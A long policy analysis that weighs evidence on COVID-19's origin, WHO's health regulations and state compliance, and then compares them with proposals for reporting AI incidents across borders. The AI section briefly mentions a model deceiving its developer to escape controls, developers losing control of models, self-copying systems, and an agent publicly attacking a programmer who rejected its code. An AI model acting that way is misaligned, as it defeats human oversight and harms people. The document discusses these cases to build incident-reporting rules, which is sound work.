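China's refusal is weak evidence about whether the source was an animal or a laboratory, although people often take it as a sign of a laboratory leak. China has also withheld the farm records that might confirm an animal origin, and its preferred explanation would clear both its markets and its laboratories. The missing records limit what "best supported" can mean. Scientists could study the market because some samples from it became public, but almost nothing from the laboratories did.

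### The evidence for a market origin

Investigators identified 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. Of those whose history was known, about a third had a link to the Huanan seafood market, and 45% had no link to any market. Worobey and colleagues found in 2022 that even patients without a link to Huanan tended to live near it.

The market had sold live animals that can catch the virus, including raccoon dogs. After the authorities closed it on 1 January 2020, Chinese scientists found the virus in 73 of 923 samples from stalls, drains and equipment. Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2024) later found genetic traces of raccoon dogs and other susceptible species in the same stalls as the virus. SAGO calls this the most compelling evidence of possible spread from animals to people.

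The early virus also had two lineages, A and B, and both were found at the market. Pekar and colleagues calculated that a single introduction into humans was highly unlikely to have produced both. Repeated infection from animals would explain two introductions more easily than a laboratory accident would. But the lineages differ by only two mutations, so critics think one may have evolved from the other in people.

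The strongest objection is that nobody has found an infected animal. All 457 animals that authorities sampled in and around the market tested negative, and researchers have found no trace of the virus in tens of thousands of other animals in China. Confirmation came quickly with SARS. After a second spillover at the end of 2003, Chinese authorities tested 18 animals at a market in Guangdong and found 14 positive.

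Supporters of a market origin can fairly reply that the animals that mattered most were probably gone before anyone sampled them. WHO's list of the species tested at Huanan does not include raccoon dogs. A later survey of nearly 2,000 game animals covered only 95 raccoon dogs and mostly sampled wild rather than farmed animals. Even for SARS, 1,107 samples from civet farms in 12 provinces came back negative. These negative results weaken the case for the market much less than negative results from a thorough search of its suppliers would have.

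A second objection is that the market may only have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere. One infected shopper in a crowded building could have started a cluster there and left the virus on the stalls. The virologist Jesse Bloom reported in 2023 that viral material in the market samples did not correlate with raccoon dog DNA. It correlated better with DNA from fish, which don't catch the virus, so people had probably spread it around the building by the time the samples were taken. The early case count may also have been biased toward people linked to the market. Under the first Chinese case definition, pneumonia patients with such a link could count as suspected cases without first failing to improve on antibiotics, so doctors would have found them more easily. That bias does not readily explain why patients without a link lived near the market, although nearby hospitals may have looked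 harder for cases.

### The evidence for a laboratory-related origin

A laboratory-related origin could mean that a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting bat samples, or that a stored or altered virus infected someone in a laboratory. The evidence for such an origin is mostly circumstantial. The outbreak began in a city with a major centre of research on this family of viruses, while the virus's closest known relatives came from bats in Laos and Yunnan, far to the south.

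ODNI (2023), a declassified report from the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, describes practices at the Wuhan institute that made an accident possible. As of January 2019, researchers there were working with SARS-like coronaviruses at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four. Some probably took inadequate precautions at least some of the time. The institute's researchers had also combined parts of different coronaviruses, sometimes with techniques that could make the changes hard to detect. Several researchers fell ill in autumn 2019, but ODNI considers the illnesses uninformative because the symptoms could have had many causes.

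Another argument concerns the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that helps it infect human cells. The virus's closest known relatives lack one. In 2018 the American research group EcoHealth Alliance and partners including the Wuhan institute sought US funding for a project called DEFUSE, which discussed introducing such sites into bat coronaviruses. The funder rejected the proposal. SAGO replies that similar sites occur naturally in other coronaviruses and that these viruses often exchange genetic material. It finds that natural evolution readily explains the site, but concedes that the biological data do not rule out a man-made origin.

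The strongest objection is that nobody has shown that a laboratory had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak. The institute's closest known virus, RaTG13, matches the COVID-19 virus at about 96% of its genome, which leaves well over 1,000 differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters. ODNI would expect a direct ancestor to match at more than 99%, which means fewer than 300 differences, and it found no indication that the institute held such a virus. Another objection is that the first known cases clustered around a market across the Yangtze from the institute. The city's disease control centre did move a laboratory to a site near the market in early December 2019, but no public evidence shows that that laboratory held the virus either.

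Supporters can reply that the absence of evidence means little because outsiders have never examined the records. The institute said its staff had tested negative for antibodies, but nobody independent has checked. According to ODNI, China's National Security Commission investigated the institute in early 2020 and took blood from its researchers. So the Chinese government may have much better evidence on this question than anyone else, whichever answer that evidence supports.

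### What intelligence agencies concluded

American agencies have disagreed since their first joint assessment in 2021. The table gives their positions in January 2025, except where it states another date.

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural | Low in 2021 |
| FBI | Laboratory-related | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory-related | Low |
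| CIA | Laboratory-related | Low |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided in 2023 | – |

The CIA had been undecided until then. CP24's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025) reports that the change was not based on new intelligence, and explains that low confidence means the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. ODNI attributes the disagreement between agencies largely to how they weigh intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. An outsider therefore learns rather little from counting the agencies on each side. All the agencies rejected the idea that China developed the virus as a weapon.

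More documents came out in 2026. In June the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained a memo dated 17 January 2025 through a lawsuit. The group's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the agencies planned a panel of outside experts, though the memo does not show whether they created one. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but the government blacked out which agencies and why. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the laboratory explanation, quotes a memo from October 2023 in which the National Intelligence Council wrote "No specific action planned" for the first two gaps on its list of unanswered questions.

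Also in June, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released files that she said linked American-funded research to the Wuhan institute. She accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of lying to Congress, which he has repeatedly denied. Nobody had independently verified the documents, and the agencies still had no definitive conclusion, according to Çebi Demir (2026), *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*. In November, a retired CIA officer disputed the government's claim that it could release no more records, according to Kamb (2026), *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*.

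The subtitle of the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), "The True Origins of Covid-19", conveys far more certainty than the government's own agencies have expressed. Two of them also concluded that the virus came from a lab, but with low confidence.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military biological facility in the city, and in 1980 the US government asked the Soviet government for an explanation. Soviet officials again blamed the meat. The IHR did not cover anthrax at the time, so they did not require the Soviet Union to report the outbreak. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the official account. Some American scientists, including the Harvard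 biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

The concealment lasted 13 years and ended only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In May 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said that the military had caused the outbreak.

Scientific proof began with tissue samples and autopsy notes that two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden. At least 66 people had died. In 1993 the pathologists and American colleagues published findings on 42 of them, whose damaged lungs and chest lymph nodes showed that they had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them. Meselson took a team to the city and asked survivors and relatives where each victim had been in early April. In 1994 the team reported in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the military facility.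 Animals had died of anthrax further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

The Sverdlovsk case shows that a government can hide the cause of an outbreak for more than a decade, even when a rival power suspects the truth. The same method is less likely to work for COVID-19. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so mapping the victims showed where the cloud of spores had gone. COVID-19 patients infected others, and by February 2020 the cases in Wuhan were distributed much like the city's population. Investigators of an AI incident may have computer logs, but investigators of an old outbreak depend on whatever evidence people happened to keep. If the blood samples taken from the Wuhan researchers still exist, they could be as valuable as the Sverdlovsk tissue samples.

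### Keeping the inquiry apart from the emergency

Many people think inquiries into causes should be separate from the emergency response. WHO depends on the affected government's cooperation during an outbreak, and officials will be more careful about what they show its doctors if those doctors are also collecting evidence for a possible lawsuit. Calling for an inquiry can also have serious political consequences. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. China gave trade reasons, but many observers saw the tariffs as retaliation.

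Air accident investigation is the usual model for investigating an outbreak's origin. Under international aviation rules, its sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts decide on blame and compensation separately. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built have a right to take part in the investigation by the country where it crashed. The IHR give other states no comparable right after an outbreak.

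But an origin inquiry cannot wait until the emergency is over. Closing and disinfecting the Huanan market was a sensible health measure, but it destroyed evidence that no later mission could recover. It would be better to run the inquiry alongside the emergency response, with its own staff and purpose. One team could treat patients while another collected samples from animals, drains and laboratory freezers and stored duplicates abroad.

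SAGO's general method, which WHO published in 2024, could make such work less accusatory. For any new pathogen, its standard steps include a check for laboratory breaches as well as studies of patients, animals, the environment and the pathogen's genome. A government would find it easier to accept a laboratory review done after every such outbreak than one that singles it out. But the method is only guidance, and a government can still refuse.

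The main argument against separating inquiry from blame is that nobody will prevent a repeat without knowing who did what. Other laboratories would not learn which practice to change from a general finding that "an accident occurred", and managers who face no consequences may not change it. While the Soviet Union blamed meat, it had no public reason to close the facility or improve its safety. Something similar may be happening with coronavirus research. SAGO describes experiments published in 2025 on a newly found bat coronavirus that can enter human cells. The Wuhan institute's biosafety committee had approved the work in a level 2 laboratory with negative air pressure and protective equipment. SAGO responded that countries should consider placing such viruses in a higher risk group.

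That recommendation did not depend on knowing how COVID-19 began. Governments can tighten laboratory rules and test wildlife farms at the same time, because both are plausible sources of the next pandemic. Edward Holmes and other virologists who favour an animal origin argue in The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025) that the dispute is hampering prevention. They have a point about accusations made without evidence, but a firm answer would still help governments decide where to spend limited money, and the industry or institution responsible would find it harder to ignore.

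Separating the inquiry from blame also works less well when the finding about the source nearly settles who was at fault. If investigators proved that the virus had escaped from a particular laboratory, a disclaimer about blame would not stop other countries from demanding compensation, and the host government would know this before it let the investigators in. States could agree that the inquiry's findings could not be used in compensation claims, which would probably improve access. But victims would then find it harder to get compensation, unless a fund paid them regardless of fault.

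## Why states comply, and what happens when they do not

Compliance with the IHR means doing what the rules require, whatever the motive. A government that notifies WHO on time only because a newspaper is about to print the story has complied. A government that learns of an outbreak three weeks late but then meets every deadline has also complied. A government that keeps foreign investigators out of its laboratories may still be complying.

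### Unwilling or unable

A health ministry that hides an outbreak until the tourist season ends is unwilling to comply. A ministry without a laboratory that can identify the virus is unable to comply, and a fine would leave it with even less money for a laboratory. A rough way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether more money and staff would have prevented the breach.

Many cases involve both unwillingness and inability. Over a third of the focal points that Packer and colleagues surveyed needed clearance from other offices before notifying, so an official may want to notify when the government does not. Inability can also result from a government's own choices, if it could afford disease surveillance but spends the money on other things for ten years. The amended Article 44 requires states to maintain or increase their own funding "as necessary", but only "subject to applicable law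 and available resources", which any finance ministry can easily cite to justify not doing so.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They blamed most breaches on unclear rules, lack of capacity and the time it takes to change a country's laws and institutions. If they are right, helping states comply works better than punishing them. Their account fits the duty to build core capacities, which well under half of states reported meeting by the first deadline in 2012. It is less useful for explaining breaches of the rules on travel restrictions. Sending WHO the reasons for a border closure takes almost no effort, yet in February 2020 only 23 of the 72 states with restrictions had reported them.

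### What takes the place of sanctions

The IHR carry no penalties, so compliance depends on a government's concern for its reputation, its need for help, review by its peers, and the chance that someone else will expose an outbreak.

A good reputation can bring small rewards, such as praise that a ministry can cite when it next applies for money. In March 2026 Tanzanian officials met WHO and other partners in Arusha for a quarterly review of the country's core capacities, supported by the Pandemic Fund. Zawya's *Tanzania Strengthens Leadership in International Health Regulations (IHR) Implementation* (2026) reports that a WHO official praised Tanzania as one of the African countries that most regularly submit the mandatory annual report. But the praise was for submitting reports, which is easier to check than their accuracy.

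The need for help is a stronger motive to comply, since a government can hardly ask for vaccines and foreign doctors while denying that it has an outbreak. This motive matters most to poor countries. The United States and China have their own laboratories and specialists, so WHO gains little influence over them by offering assistance.

Peer review is mostly voluntary, and reviewers who expect their own country to be reviewed next have some reason to be lenient. When others expose an outbreak, they can affect even a government that doesn't care about WHO's help or approval, because trading partners will impose restrictions once they learn of the outbreak. But exposure doesn't help a country that failed to report because it never detected the disease.

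### What the 2024 amendments added

The new National IHR Authorities are meant to coordinate ministries that previously left the Regulations to a single office in the health department. This could help where a focal point lacks influence, but the amendments do not expressly let focal points notify WHO without clearance. Some governments also needed new legislation before they could make the change. Croatia, for example, postponed it because it had to amend its law on infectious diseases.

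Article 54 bis created a committee of all States Parties, which must meet at least once every two years and adopt its terms of reference by consensus. WHO scheduled the committee's first meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) report in *WHO*, an article for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, that the draft terms describe the committee's work as "collaboration and peer-learning". A subcommittee would give technical advice. Under the draft, the committee's chair and vice-chair would choose the subcommittee's members from WHO's lists of experts, with help from WHO staff.

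Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar object that this gives governments too little control and that the draft provides for no oversight of WHO itself. As an example, they say WHO had published no assessments for the Bundibugyo epidemic of whether countries could get the health products they needed. Article 13 now requires such assessments in an emergency, so if that is right, WHO was failing to comply with a duty less than a year old.

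Developing countries had wanted a new fund. They got the Coordinating Financial Mechanism instead, which is supposed to work out how much money countries lack and list existing funds. It is accountable to the World Health Assembly.

Stronger proposals on compliance also failed. In January 2022 the United States proposed a Compliance Committee of government experts, six from each WHO region. It could have asked a state for information, gathered more on that state's territory with its consent, and recommended improvements. The European Union also wanted a body focused on compliance, but the final text is closer to the model that African states put forward. Other states tried to narrow the freedom that Article 43 gives governments to restrict travel, but states agreed only to the option of holding consultations through the Director-General.

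### Eleven rejections

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) said they had to complete approval procedures at home. Brazil, Canada and the Philippines supported the amendments in the same letters. The shorter timetable that states adopted in 2022 probably caused several of these rejections. Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet critical of WHO, reports in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) that Canada has since accepted the amendments and that they took effect there on 19 May 2026.

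The other four were Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States. Argentina referred to "legal, institutional and budgetary implications" and Israel to "the continuation of the current circumstances". Italy gave no reason.

The American letter gave no reason either, but Kennedy and Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the decision publicly in July 2025. Observador (2025) reports that they saw the amendments as a threat to the country's sovereign right to make its own health policy, and to free speech, privacy and personal liberty. They also complained that the amendments did too little about WHO's exposure to political influence and censorship, especially from China.

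Some governments accepted the amendments with limits. Switzerland entered a reservation on the duty to counter misinformation, citing freedom of expression. France, Hungary and Ireland used a clause that gives a state up to a year longer to adjust its laws. The clause allows a state that cannot comply yet to say so without rejecting the amendments.

States that rejected the amendments have not accepted the pandemic emergency as a level of alarm. If the Director-General declared one, they would still have their older duties, because every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC.

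### Leaving WHO without leaving the IHR

The American withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump ordered it. The WHO Constitution has no article on withdrawal, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave, on condition that it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for the year. It left without paying, and WHO has no legal means of collecting the debt (Vanguard, 2026). WHO can suspend a debtor's vote, but that is no threat to a state that is leaving. The United States had provided about 18% of WHO's funding, and WHO cut its management team by half.

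The IHR probably still bind the United States. Phelan and Gostin treat being a member of WHO and being a party to the Regulations as separate, and the text supports them. The Holy See, for example, is a party but not a member. Article 64 allows "any State not a Member of WHO which has become a party" to withdraw on six months' notice. A former member fits that description, so leaving WHO would not by itself end a state's obligations under the Regulations.

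The argument against this is that regulations come into force "for all Members" under Article 22 of the WHO Constitution, so if the duty rests on membership, it should end when a state leaves. Article 64 also seems to have been written for states that joined the IHR from outside WHO, and nothing in the Regulations deals directly with a member that leaves. No court has settled the question. But Observador reports that the US State Department took the view in 2025 that the amendments would bind the country despite its withdrawal from WHO, which makes it awkward for Washington to argue that the older text does not.

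On this reading, the United States must still notify WHO of outbreaks and answer requests for verification, but it has lost its vote on future amendments. It also keeps the conditions it attached in 2006. One leaves duties on core capacities to state governments where the US Constitution gives them the power. Under another, reporting a risk abroad is not "practicable" if it would undermine military operations. Iran objected to both, but one state's objection cannot block a reservation.

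Outsiders cannot easily check whether the United States still notifies WHO of events, because Article 11 limits what WHO may disclose and WHO's published figures are mostly regional. Argentina, which has also announced its departure from WHO, cooperated during the hantavirus outbreak, but that does not prove it notifies WHO of every event it should.

### Samples in return for vaccines

The IHR require a government to share information about a virus but not the virus itself. Indonesia used this gap in 2007, when it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford it. The dispute led to a 2011 WHO framework under which flu vaccine makers promise products or money in return for using the samples.

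The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025 without the United States, would extend this bargain to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and manufacturers that joined the system would share vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its output as it was produced, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. The Bundibugyo epidemic would not trigger this provision, because it is a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

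The details belong in the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is unfinished and is holding up the treaty's signature. When talks resumed on 14 September 2026, developing countries pressed for binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Negotiators also disagreed about which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases could take part, and what a government must do after detecting a pathogen, according to *WHO*, another Third World Network article (Ramakrishnan 2026).

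The African Group wants countries or regional centres to keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or centre for access and another with WHO for sharing benefits. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*, which summarises reporting by Health Policy Watch, reports that Indonesia, speaking for a wider group of countries, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. The African proposal would give poorer countries bargaining power, but every extra contract could delay research in the weeks when it is most urgent.

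WAM's *WHO welcomes adoption of UN political declaration on pandemic prevention* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics on 13 October, and that WHO used the occasion to urge states to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. The ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November without a final text, though Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on both access and legally binding benefit-sharing. More rounds will follow in January, February and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The treaty will then still need 60 ratifications to take effect.

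### Would penalties help?

States have often ignored their duties without consequences, and the case for enforcement starts there. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered Chayes and Chayes by arguing that high compliance may only show that a treaty requires little. They argued that when rules require real sacrifices, states gain more by cheating, so penalties become necessary. The IHR seem to support this argument. States readily name a focal point, which takes little effort, but often fail to carry out duties that could reduce their trade.

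But the Regulations' legal form makes penalties hard to introduce. A state can opt out of an amendment by sending a letter before the deadline, so a penalty clause would mainly bind governments that never expected to be penalized. States can also avoid penalties by leaving a treaty, as Canada did after announcing its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2011, when it was far off its emissions target. A withdrawal does more harm to a health regime, because the next outbreak may start in the state that left. A reporting system for AI would be even more vulnerable to withdrawals, since a few countries host most of the leading developers.

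Still, the American withdrawal is poor evidence that enforcement drives states away, and it shows that leniency does not guarantee participation. The United States left an organisation that had never penalised it, and rejected amendments creating a new committee that must be "non-punitive". Under a different president, it had proposed a tougher committee.

Penalties make states comply more easily when leaving the treaty would hurt them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts its members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it covers, which gave governments a reason to join. WHO could copy this only by withholding warnings or vaccines from non-members, which would let disease spread further, including to members.

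The argument against penalties is therefore stronger than the argument for them, at least for serious breaches such as hiding an outbreak, where someone would also have to prove what the government knew. It is much weaker against publicity, which need not be limited to travel restrictions. WHO could also publish how quickly each government answered its requests for verification. This would not require inspectors or a judgement about motives, and a government could easily improve its record. It would not reveal an outbreak that WHO had never heard of. The draft terms for the new committee include "adherence to requirements" of an administrative nature among its subjects, so states might be able to start there without another amendment.

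## What an outbreak-style reporting system for AI would contain

No international body does for AI incidents what WHO does for outbreaks, but most parts of the IHR have some counterpart in an AI law, guideline or proposal. Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, draws the comparison most directly in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*. Truby cites the IHR, nuclear accident treaties and the contact points police use for cybercrime, and argues that governments could combine these tools without creating a new agency.

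### A list and a test

The IHR's decision instrument starts with four diseases that a state must report after a single case. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a similar list of three AI incidents: an AI system helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the unauthorised removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever has them run it); and a developer losing control of a model. Each calls for immediate escalation even if nobody has yet come to harm.

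The list is one step in a flowchart of eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how certain is that?
2. Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, such as military use?
3. Is it on the list for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, officials assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
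6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident can have one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means the incident requires no international response. Gomez and colleagues chose the criteria from 27 candidates. They left out intent, partly because officials can rarely establish it early and partly because the IHR apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

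They then ran ten incidents through the flowchart, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They also varied the details, such as the number of countries affected.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised deepfakes, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
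| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves), left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| Chatbots were linked to psychological harm among their users | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
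| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI played a clear part. The deepfake and psychological harm incidents qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion let assessors count many small harms together. When Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's quantified descriptions, neither incident reached the "severe" level in any single category, so both results depended on judgement.

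The ricin case shows how the flowchart differs from the IHR. The flowchart's first question is whether AI was a cause, but under the IHR a state must report a dangerous pneumonia before anyone knows its cause. Truby would include events in which governments only suspect AI involvement. This is closer to a duty to report events whatever their cause, and it fits his expectation that an AI emergency will at first look like an ordinary outage or security failure. But governments have many outages, and someone can suspect AI in most of them, so the test would have to require a credible reason for the suspicion.

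### Why waiting for harm fails

Gomez and colleagues find that laws requiring confirmed harm miss dangerous events. A developer may see its model help a user with a biological weapon but cannot see what the user does next, and a hospital that later sees the victims may know nothing about the model. They call this detection asymmetry. They would require escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the result.

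Existing rules miss incidents for three other reasons. Most rules assess incidents one at a time. Some use legal tests that developers can hardly apply to their data, such as whether an incident infringed EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. The rules are also designed for distinct events, but some harms continue without a clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking such figures and reporting abnormal rises, much as health officials watch for more dengue cases than usual. There are not yet agreed definitions or enough years of data to establish what is normal.

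The study is better evidence about the laws than about the proposed replacement. Anyone can check whether a law makes harm a condition for reporting, but the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes. The team acknowledges that other assessors might have judged them differently. When Haustein and colleagues tested the IHR's instrument, they could compare the answers with those of an outside expert panel.

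### Deadlines and recipients

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a US government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert exploit a software flaw, it would have to report any case in which a non-expert did so with the model's help, even if no damage followed. This definition covers near misses, but the developer writes the claims, so a vaguely worded case would produce few reports.

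Current legal duties are narrower. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that does not sign the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The paper also describes the two American state laws in the table. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists all the code's deadlines.

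| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases requires physical harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
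| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident involving a large developer's model | 72 hours | New York State |

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls. Gomez and colleagues found this to be the only reporting trigger in either SB 53 or the EU AI Act that clearly applies without confirmed harm. SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or property damage exceeds $1 billion. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below that threshold.

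New York's 72-hour deadline matches the IHR's combined limit for assessing and notifying an event. But the developer's duty under New York's law ends with a report to the state, whereas the IHR's deadlines end with a report to the rest of the world through WHO. None of the three laws requires anyone to notify an affected country outside its own jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act comes closest. For serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the European Commission immediately through the EU's rapid-alert procedure for dangerous products, which also reaches other member states. California may pass reports to the US federal government but doesn't have to. If a Californian model disrupted hospitals in Brazil, SB 53 wouldn't require the company or the state to warn Brazil.

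Reporting rules in other countries have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, some of which set no deadline beyond "prompt" or "immediate". None of the instruments it examined imposes a binding duty to report near misses. India has one of the shorter deadlines because AI-assisted hacking falls under an older rule that gives organisations six hours to notify the national cybersecurity response team.

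### Contact points and the US–China channel

Truby wants every country to name an AI emergency contact that others can reach at any hour, like the National Focal Points under the IHR. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime already has a 24-hour network, but according to Just Security it serves only the convention's parties, and only for police cooperation. When Grok was producing sexualised deepfakes, each government acted under its own law and on its own timetable, and the chatbot kept producing them for users elsewhere.

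The newest contact point would link only the United States and China, which announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The American text refers to "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". The quoted passages don't define an incident or set a deadline.

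In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the US-China channel on AI as being set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing the official text of his speech, writes in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) that each country would tell the other about serious incidents linked to its own models. The duty to report would therefore depend on which country the model came from, whereas under the IHR it depends on where the event occurs. If an American model caused damage in China, the United States would have to send the warning, although Chinese officials might see the damage first.

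Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks. Neither that article nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions any use of the channel. The governments could have used it privately, but Bessent's wording nine days earlier suggests that it was not yet working.

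### Acting on outside reports

WHO can ask a government to verify a report of a health threat, but no office can ask a foreign government to verify a report of an AI incident. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database already collect press reports, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs its own monitor. California must also give members of the public a way to report critical incidents.

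Such an office would sometimes know more than the developers. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and that combining every developer's data would not have revealed the pattern. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that third parties monitor how AI systems behave through their public interfaces, as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm. This would miss models that a company runs only in-house. For those, the best source may be an employee, who would need more protection than the IHR give informants.

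### Declaring an AI emergency

In Truby's plan, governments would agree in advance on a severity scale, a set of triggers and a global coordinator within the United Nations. They would also prepare ways to reach the public if digital networks became unreliable, including authenticated radio messages. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and that no country could cope with alone. That last condition makes his threshold higher than the one for a PHEIC and closer to that for a pandemic emergency. Gostin criticised the pandemic emergency for coming almost too late. A lower warning level would be more useful for an AI system that could copy itself within hours.

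Governments would also need to know what a declaration allows them to do. Chatham House (2026) observes that lasting rules usually follow disasters, as the nuclear safety conventions followed Chernobyl. It therefore recommends drafting agreements now and keeping them ready. The precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which American officials had drafted years before other governments were willing to adopt it. A drafted agreement saves time only if governments still want it when the emergency comes. Even after several years of COVID-19, they still have not finished a pathogen-sharing annex.

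### National capacities

Incident reports are of little use if the government receiving them can't act on them. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, notes that California, New York and the EU now require such reports, while the United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold. In a report described by TIME, a London think tank says Britain lacks the powers to respond to an AI-enabled disaster. The think tank recommends letting officials compel companies to share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

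China has gone further in its written policies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee, updated that September, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend monitoring models' inputs and outputs in real time. But Zhang and colleagues point out that China's measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators also require each leading developer to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safeguards for each level of danger.

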